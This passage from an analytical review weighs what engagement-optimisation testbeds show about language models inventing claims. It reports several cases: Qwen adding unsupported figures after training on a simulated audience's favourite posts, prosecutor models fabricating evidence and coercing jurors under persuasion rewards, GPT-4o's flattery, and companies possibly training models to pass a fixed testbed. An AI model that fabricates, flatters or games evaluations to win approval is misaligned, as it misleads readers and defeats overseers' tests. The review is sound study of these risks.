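Most of the advantage thus came from features that need not involve falsehood, and an author could write longer posts with fewer links without AI. Fewer links may make claims harder to check, but Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the posts were accurate. They also counted reactions and comments instead of views, so they can't separate readers' preferences from the effects of ranking. Posts with links might get less engagement because readers leave to follow the link or because LinkedIn shows these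 posts to fewer people.

The study is observational, so AI may not have caused the difference. Wu and colleagues point out that people may be more likely to use AI on posts they especially want to succeed. Two of the researchers work for Artificial Societies, a company that simulates audiences, and so have a commercial interest in the subject.

The researchers also followed 44,936 authors over time. Those whose AI scores rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting period and posted 10.7% more often. More posts can mean more false ones even if the share of false posts stays the same. But authors whose scores fell by at least 0.1 also posted 4.5% more often, while those whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often, so something other than AI use must explain at least part of the difference in posting frequency.

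Some of the comments may have been automated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that within a few months LinkedIn had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments. If other automated comments got through, the measured engagement partly reflects software reacting to software.

### LinkedIn changes the rewards

LinkedIn has since tried to make generic AI posts less successful. CNN's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026) reported in October that users clicked the new button more than a million times in its first two weeks. The company also trained a model to recognise low-quality AI content, with help from a team of mostly former journalists and social-media experts. Posts the model flags are less likely to spread beyond the author's direct connections.

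LinkedIn says that views of what it classifies as AI slop have fallen by 40%. This figure is hard to interpret because it depends on LinkedIn's own classification software. The measured views would fall if readers saw fewer generic posts, but also if authors learned to avoid the patterns that the software detects.

Wu and colleagues' data end before the button appeared, so the 1.5% advantage may have shrunk or reversed. Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, told CNN that users often run a post through an AI model, find that it performs poorly and ask his team why. If such results are now typical, a testbed based on the platform's rewards in early 2026 would be out of date. But the new rules target generic writing, not false claims, so they might only encourage AI users to write more informally, and a lively post with an invented statistic could still do well.

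### Exaggerated wording on Weibo

There is some evidence that real readers reward exaggeration. In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) define rhetorical distortion as framing that makes something seem more important, urgent, new or emotional than the information warrants. A commentator who calls a 0.3% fall in the markets a "catastrophic collapse" distorts the news in this sense without giving a false figure.

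They used keyword rules to find candidate posts and gpt-4o-mini to check them. Of 3,240 Weibo posts from 69 accounts, 134 were positive. For each post they fitted the equation

**log(1 + engagement) = account average + β × flagged + γ × log(length) + error**

where "flagged" is 1 for a distorted post and 0 for any other. The account average means that a celebrity's flagged posts are compared with that celebrity's other posts, and not with those of an unknown user. The estimate of β was 0.18 for reposts and 0.20 for likes, which correspond to increases of about 20% and 22%. Comments also rose, but the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

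The p-values for reposts and likes were 0.02 and 0.04, which imply 95% intervals of roughly 3% to 39% and 1% to 48%. Yu and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. After a correction for testing three kinds of engagement, the results would be borderline at best.

The importance of the news may also explain some of the apparent reward for exaggeration. Accounts tend to use words like "breaking" and "historic" when something important has happened, and people share important news whatever the wording. Yu and colleagues found that their method often wrongly flagged factual Chinese news reports because of words like "historic". A randomised test of two wordings for the same event, like Upworthy's headline tests, would avoid this problem.

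Even a clear result would concern a different kind of distortion from the one in El and Zou's headline figure. Their probe would not flag the phrase "catastrophic collapse" if the numbers were right, and the Weibo method would miss an invented death toll in a calmly worded sentence.

Yu and colleagues also examined posts on X and their top five replies. The replies scored 3.5 times as high for distortion as the posts, and 1.5 times as high among texts of similar length. A testbed that measures only the post therefore misses some of the most exaggerated text that readers see with it.

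### From engagement to falsehood

Each case provides evidence for a different part of El and Zou's explanation.

| Case | Did anyone train the model on people's reactions? | What real people did | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLlama | Yes, on past clicks | Clicked 6.7% more | Not measured |
| GPT-4o update | Partly, on user ratings | Seemed to like it in early tests | Flattery after release |
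| LinkedIn posts | No, not on LinkedIn engagement | Reacted slightly more to AI-assisted posts | Falsehood not measured |
| Weibo posts | No | Shared and liked distorted posts more | Distorted wording, but not falsehood |

Nobody in these cases trained a model on real people's engagement and measured the rate of false claims before and after. The GPT-4o update comes closest, but OpenAI changed several things at once, and false claims were not the main harm.

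Combining the other cases does not fill the gap. Even if training on clicks works and readers reward exaggeration, a model trained on clicks may not learn to exaggerate, because it can gain clicks in many other ways. AdLlama may have done so by making offers clearer. In El and Zou's testbed, Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation rate fell.

Meta could test the missing step with the data from its experiment. The advertiser's original text could serve the same purpose as the news article in El and Zou's testbed, and a probe could flag any factual claim in a suggestion that the original doesn't support. With about 17,400 advertisers in each group and a flagged rate of around 2%, the standard error of the difference would be at most about 0.15 percentage points, even if each advertiser counted as a single observation. That is precise enough to detect an increase of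 about 0.3 points, roughly the rise in misrepresentation when El and Zou trained Llama on sales pitches with text feedback. Researchers could also run the probe on both all the model's suggestions and the ads that ran, to find out how many unsupported claims the advertisers removed.

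## Existence proof, upper bound or forecast?

There is no live measurement of how engagement training affects false claims, so people have to reason from testbeds. The evidence they need depends on how strong their claim is.

### What El and Zou's result proves

A result works as an existence proof if the harm really occurred in the testbed and the researchers state the conditions. In El and Zou's social-media task, the clearest harm is the rise in the share of posts with unsupported numbers, from 1.66% to 4.79%, after Qwen was trained with text feedback. If posts are independent, the difference is about four standard errors. Chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so it can't be explained by the number of comparisons in the experiment, which has 40 of this kind (five probes, two models, two training methods and two audiences), although a few of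 those would probably look significant by luck. Qwen's rate also rose with the demographic audience, by about two and a half standard errors.

However, disinformation on social media rose in only three of the eight combinations, all with Qwen. One clear case is enough for an existence proof, so the combinations where disinformation fell don't refute it. They do contradict El and Zou's broader conclusion that optimising for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment". Llama's results also suggest that a model can please an audience more while inventing less, but the evidence is weak because the largest fall, from 7.78% to 5.53%, is only about two standard errors.

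Assuming the probe's false alarms did not increase, the result shows that a small model can start adding more unsupported numbers after training on a simulated audience's favourite posts. It doesn't quite show that the audience's taste was the cause, because no copy of the model was trained on randomly chosen posts for comparison.

### When an existence proof is informative

One objection is that existence proofs are easy to produce. Language models will write falsehoods on request, so a researcher who tries enough prompts, personas and rewards can produce almost any harm in at least one set-up. If 40 independent set-ups each had a 5% chance of showing a harmful effect by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would show it.

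This is a fair criticism of some results. How much a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been if the claim were false:

**new odds = old odds × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if the claim is false)**

Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that training for engagement can make a model less accurate. If the researchers told the model to lie, the flagged rate would rise whether or not the claim is true, so a rise should not change the odds. Suppose instead that they told it to be accurate, and that the rate had a 60% chance of rising if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A rise should then move the odds from 1:1 to 12:1.

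An existence proof is most useful when it contradicts an assumption people rely on, such as that a model will stay accurate if its instructions ask for accuracy. El and Zou's prompt asked for accuracy, but Qwen's flagged rate still nearly tripled.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, tested whether a model stops inventing claims once it can recognise them. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The prosecutor's reward depended on how far this probability rose. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims that went beyond it.

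In one version, they also trained the prosecutor to tell real evidence from invented evidence. It became almost perfect at this, but used about as many misaligned strategies, such as fabrication and coercion, as a prosecutor without the extra training. A courtroom simulation is very different from a social-media platform, but this result would give a company good reason to test a plan to prevent false posts just by teaching its model to recognise them before relying on it.

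### Does every omission exaggerate harm?

A testbed's estimate of harm is an upper bound if the combined effect of the testbed's omissions and simplifications is to make harm look larger than it would be on a live platform. Nobody knows the individual effects well enough to add them up, so in practice, justifying the claim requires showing that each one makes harm look larger.

| Omitted or simplified | Testbed's estimate of the increase in harm is probably | Evidence |
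|---|---|---|
| Judge error | Too high or too low | Firm that judges often mispredict engagement, but no human test with invented figures |
| Ranking | Too low for divisive falsehoods, too high for errors that readers report | Fairly firm for angry posts on Twitter, none for invented facts |
| Moderation | Too high for the amount of harm, either way for the relative increase | Fairly firm that removals come late, weak for invented numbers |
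| Adaptation | Too high if readers grow wary, too low if they come to expect drama | Weak |
| Stakes | Too high for authors with much to lose, about right for anonymous ones | Weak, mostly individual cases |
| Scale | Too low if authors keep copying false posts that did well | Weak, mostly arithmetic and simulations |
| Strength of optimisation | Too low for companies that train for longer | Fairly firm in testbeds, untested on platforms |

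Only the lack of stakes is more likely to make the testbed's estimate too high than too low. The limited scale and light training probably make it too low, and the other omissions could have either effect.

The evidence on optimisation is the most direct. El and Zou's models made a single pass through about a thousand winning posts, while Wei and colleagues trained theirs for 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In trials with a juror who initially put the chance of conviction at 10%, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Fabrication also increased in two tasks the models were not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and a patient to follow nutrition advice.

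Scepticism made the fabrication worse in this experiment, although people who treat testbed results as upper bounds usually count sceptical readers as a safeguard. After 100 steps, models trained with a neutral juror used false information in 73% of trials, while those trained with a sceptical juror did so in nearly all trials. The sceptical juror was hard to convince but did not look up facts, so the result may not apply to readers who do. The same Qwen model also played the juror and counted the fabrications, so if it missed some kinds of false claim, that could have affected both its verdicts and its count.

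The direction of judge error is harder to guess. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks (2026)* is named for two biases in how language models simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation. A judge with these biases would give too much weight to whether a claim suits the persona's views and too little to who passed it on, so it might be too easy to fool with some claims and too hard with others.

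Some simplifications exaggerate harm. In a table of weaknesses in simulation platforms, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap (2025)* warns that beliefs may spread between simulated users without the institutions that would slow them down. For instance, an editor at a local news page may reject a false figure before anyone sees it.

### A counterexample with reach

A short calculation shows how harm can exceed the supposed bound even if moderation works. Per 1,000 posts, the probe flagged 16.6 before Qwen's training and 47.9 after it. Suppose that 70% of harmful views survive moderation. People's exposure, measured in the views that one average post gets, is then

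**exposure = flagged posts × 0.7 × reach relative to an average post**

The values for reach in the table are also invented.

| Reach of harmful posts | Before training | After training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts only, no adjustment | 16.6 | 47.9 | 2.9 |
| 1.2 times average | 13.9 | 40.2 | 2.9 |
| 3 times average | 34.9 | 100.6 | 2.9 |
| Rises from 1.2 to 3 times average | 13.9 | 100.6 | 7.2 |
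| Falls from 3 to 1.2 times average | 34.9 | 40.2 | 1.2 |

When harmful posts get 1.2 times the average reach, exposure is lower than the number of flagged posts, which is consistent with the upper-bound reading. At three times the average reach, exposure is about twice the number of flagged posts, even though moderation still prevents 30% of harmful views. The two are equal when harmful posts get 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times the average reach.

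The ratio stays at 2.9 in both cases because the same factors apply before and after training, so this counterexample does not refute a bound stated as a ratio ("harm will at most triple"). But if the new errors also spread further than the old ones, exposure could rise more than sevenfold.

The ratio of 2.9 is also an estimate, based on about 17 and 49 flagged posts. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 5.0, so a cautious upper bound would have to use 5.0. The ratios for the eight social-media disinformation combinations range from 0.7 to 2.9, and a ninth combination could exceed 2.9, especially with a different model.

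An upper bound can still make sense for a single step. If an editor can only delete drafts, the page can't publish more flagged posts than the model wrote. But this limits the number of flagged posts, not how many people see them.

### What a forecast needs

A forecast must be calibrated against human responses from a setting similar to the one being forecast. El and Zou have no human responses to their social-media posts, so their figures can't be a forecast for any platform.

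Even a calibrated simulation may not be enough for a forecast. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* points out that researchers generally can't verify an estimate for a new intervention without human responses to it. A forecast for X would also be difficult because the company keeps changing its ranking weights.

Researchers also have to predict something they don't already know. Wu and colleagues point out that many supposed predictions concern past events. Removing names and dates from the prompt doesn't reliably help, because the model may still recognise the event. In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend registering a simulation's predictions before collecting human data, preferably alongside forecasts by human experts. They had not yet seen anyone do this.

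### What authors would otherwise post

El and Zou compare a trained model with the same model before training. This is the right comparison for a company that already uses the untrained model and is deciding whether to train it for engagement. It is the wrong one for a forecast of how much harm the trained model would add to a platform:

**added harm = harm with the trained model − harm from what authors would otherwise post**

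The trained version of Qwen has a flagged rate of 4.79%. The table shows how much the answer depends on what this model replaces. The rates for the human writers are invented.

| What the author would otherwise use | Flagged rate | Change with trained Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | 1.66% | +189% |
| Untrained Llama | 7.78% | −38% |
| A careful human writer | 0.5% | +858% |
| A careless human writer | 6% | −20% |

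El and Zou did not run their probe on human writing. They could get a rough figure for it with little work, because the CNN and *Daily Mail* dataset pairs each article with the publisher's own short highlights. These would probably contain fewer errors than posts by people who want likes, so real posts about the same articles would be a better comparison. Many human authors already optimise for engagement, as Upworthy's editors did when they tested headlines, which may have raised their rate of false claims too.

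The number of posts also matters. Suppose a person at the local news page writes 100 posts a month, and 4% contain an unsupported figure. If trained Qwen writes 300 posts instead, that rate rises by only a fifth, to 4.8%, but the number of such posts rises from 4 to about 14. The added harm also depends on what the extra posts replace in readers' feeds. Exposure to falsehoods rises if they replace more accurate posts and falls if they replace less accurate ones.

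### Does the direction carry over?

The weaker reading is that only the direction or ordering of effects carries over. The main argument for it is that many errors affect every condition of an experiment equally, so they distort the levels more than the differences between conditions. Li and colleagues make this argument about their simulated news feeds, which lacked personalisation in every condition. The ratio in the reach calculation stayed at 2.9 for the same reason. In both cases, the argument fails if the missing feature affects one condition more than another.

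There is some evidence that simulated effects go in the same direction as real ones. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* mentions AgentA/B, in which 1,000 simulated shoppers tried different designs of Amazon's website. The effects went in the same direction as with people, though the simulated shoppers explored the site differently. In the largest test that Anthis and colleagues cite, GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments in the US. They say it predicted 91% of the variation in effects, but this appears to be a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to about 83% of the variation. The correlation would be just as high if every predicted effect were twice the real one, so it is evidence about the order of the effects, not their size. The experiments also measured survey answers, not behaviour on a platform.

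Wu and colleagues discuss one study in which language models kept cooperating in a repeated game even when the other player often betrayed them, and another in which models could permanently stop cooperating after a betrayal. They also cite a comparison of simulated and real survey data in which the simulated data sometimes led to the opposite conclusion. The direction of a simulated effect may therefore depend on the model, the prompt or the rules of the game.

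If the direction of an effect changes within a testbed, it is unlikely to be a reliable guide to what happens outside the testbed. By this test, some of El and Zou's findings are much stronger candidates for generalizing than their headline result.

| Harm | Combinations in which it rose |
|---|---|
| Populist language in campaign statements | 8 of 8 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 8 of 8 |
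| Disinformation in campaign statements | 7 of 8 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 5 of 8 |
| Disinformation on social media | 3 of 8 |

The agreement is somewhat weaker than these counts suggest. The two training methods share the same starting rate, so if that rate is low by chance, both appear to increase harm. This matters most for misrepresentation, where many of the increases are only a few pitches. Populist language is much more common, at 21–27% of statements before training, so it gives the best evidence of a consistent direction. That direction would still be worth checking with real voters, who may tire of populist language.

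Rankings can be unstable too. Text feedback led to more social-media disinformation than rejection fine-tuning in three of four comparisons. The probe flagged Llama's posts more often than Qwen's in all six comparisons, including the two made before training, so the most consistent ranking is by model rather than by training.

In Li and colleagues' simulation, which of two interventions worked better depended on the measure. Adding four news posts to a feed produced slightly more reactions to news than adding two news posts under celebrities' names, but the celebrity posts gave news a larger share of all reactions. A platform choosing between them would first have to decide which measure to use.

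### Using testbeds in policy and safety decisions

The best argument for testbeds is that the alternatives are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. Researchers can train a model that deceives simulated readers without deceiving people, and can compare safeguards before a company releases anything. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom, a list of forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but its effect faded as training continued. Penalties for using those strategies cut their number by more than half, though they also limited the gain in persuasiveness and reduced coercion more than distortion. Given this result, a developer could reasonably try penalties first and then check whether they work with people.

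Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory research, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They expect more uses as models improve and researchers address problems such as stereotyped answers and excessive eagerness to please.

A warning doesn't have to be certain to justify a cheap precaution. If the precaution would prevent the whole harm, it is worth taking when

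**p × size of the harm > cost of the precaution**

where p is the probability that the testbed's warning applies to the real product. Suppose the harm would cost 100 units. Adding a test for invented claims before release might cost 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if p is above 1%. Giving up engagement data altogether might cost 40 units, which requires a p above 40%. An existence proof can support the first decision but is probably too weak for the second.

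Critics worry that people will use simulations for more than this. Anthis and colleagues quote a review that concluded that proposals to replace participants with language models "conflict with foundational values of work with human participants". Wu and colleagues argue that many claims about prediction overstate what the models can do. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* adds that some simulations require too many resources for researchers to vary their settings extensively, so a decision-maker may not know how much a result depends on them.

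False reassurance may be the more serious risk. A company that tested only Llama in El and Zou's social-media task would have concluded that training for likes reduces disinformation. If a regulator required companies to pass one fixed testbed, the companies would have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and the result would become less informative about how the models behave elsewhere.

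The two sides are closer on public policy than on research. Anthis and colleagues place simulated tests of large-scale policy among the most difficult applications and suggest checking parts of such simulations with human studies. Platform-wide rules belong in this category because their effects depend on how millions of readers, authors and moderators respond to each other.

El and Zou call for stronger governance and better incentives. Their economic argument, that companies gain from engagement while the public bears much of the harm from false posts, doesn't depend on the testbed. The testbed adds evidence that a model can learn to write such posts without anyone asking it to. Together, the argument and the evidence are a good reason to require companies to measure false claims before and after they train models on engagement, but they don't justify a numerical limit based on the 188.6%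 increase.

### How to report a result

The table gives an example sentence for each reading. The first two use El and Zou's results. The other two are invented because El and Zou's data can't support an upper bound or a forecast.

| Reading | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| Existence proof | "After training on posts that a simulated audience preferred, Qwen3-8B put unsupported numbers in 4.8% of its posts, up from 1.7%, despite instructions to be accurate; Llama-3.1-8B did so less often after the same training." |
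| Direction | "Populist language became more common with both models, both training methods and both simulated audiences, so an increase with real voters is plausible, but its size is unknown." |
| Upper bound | "On this forum, training for likes will at most triple views of unsupported numbers, provided that the flagged rate rises no more than in the testbed and that the new errors spread no further, and escape moderation no more often, than the old ones." |
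| Forecast | "If the trained model replaces the page's current writers, false claims on the page will get 20,000 to 60,000 more views a month; this estimate uses responses from 2,000 of the page's readers, and we registered it before launch." |
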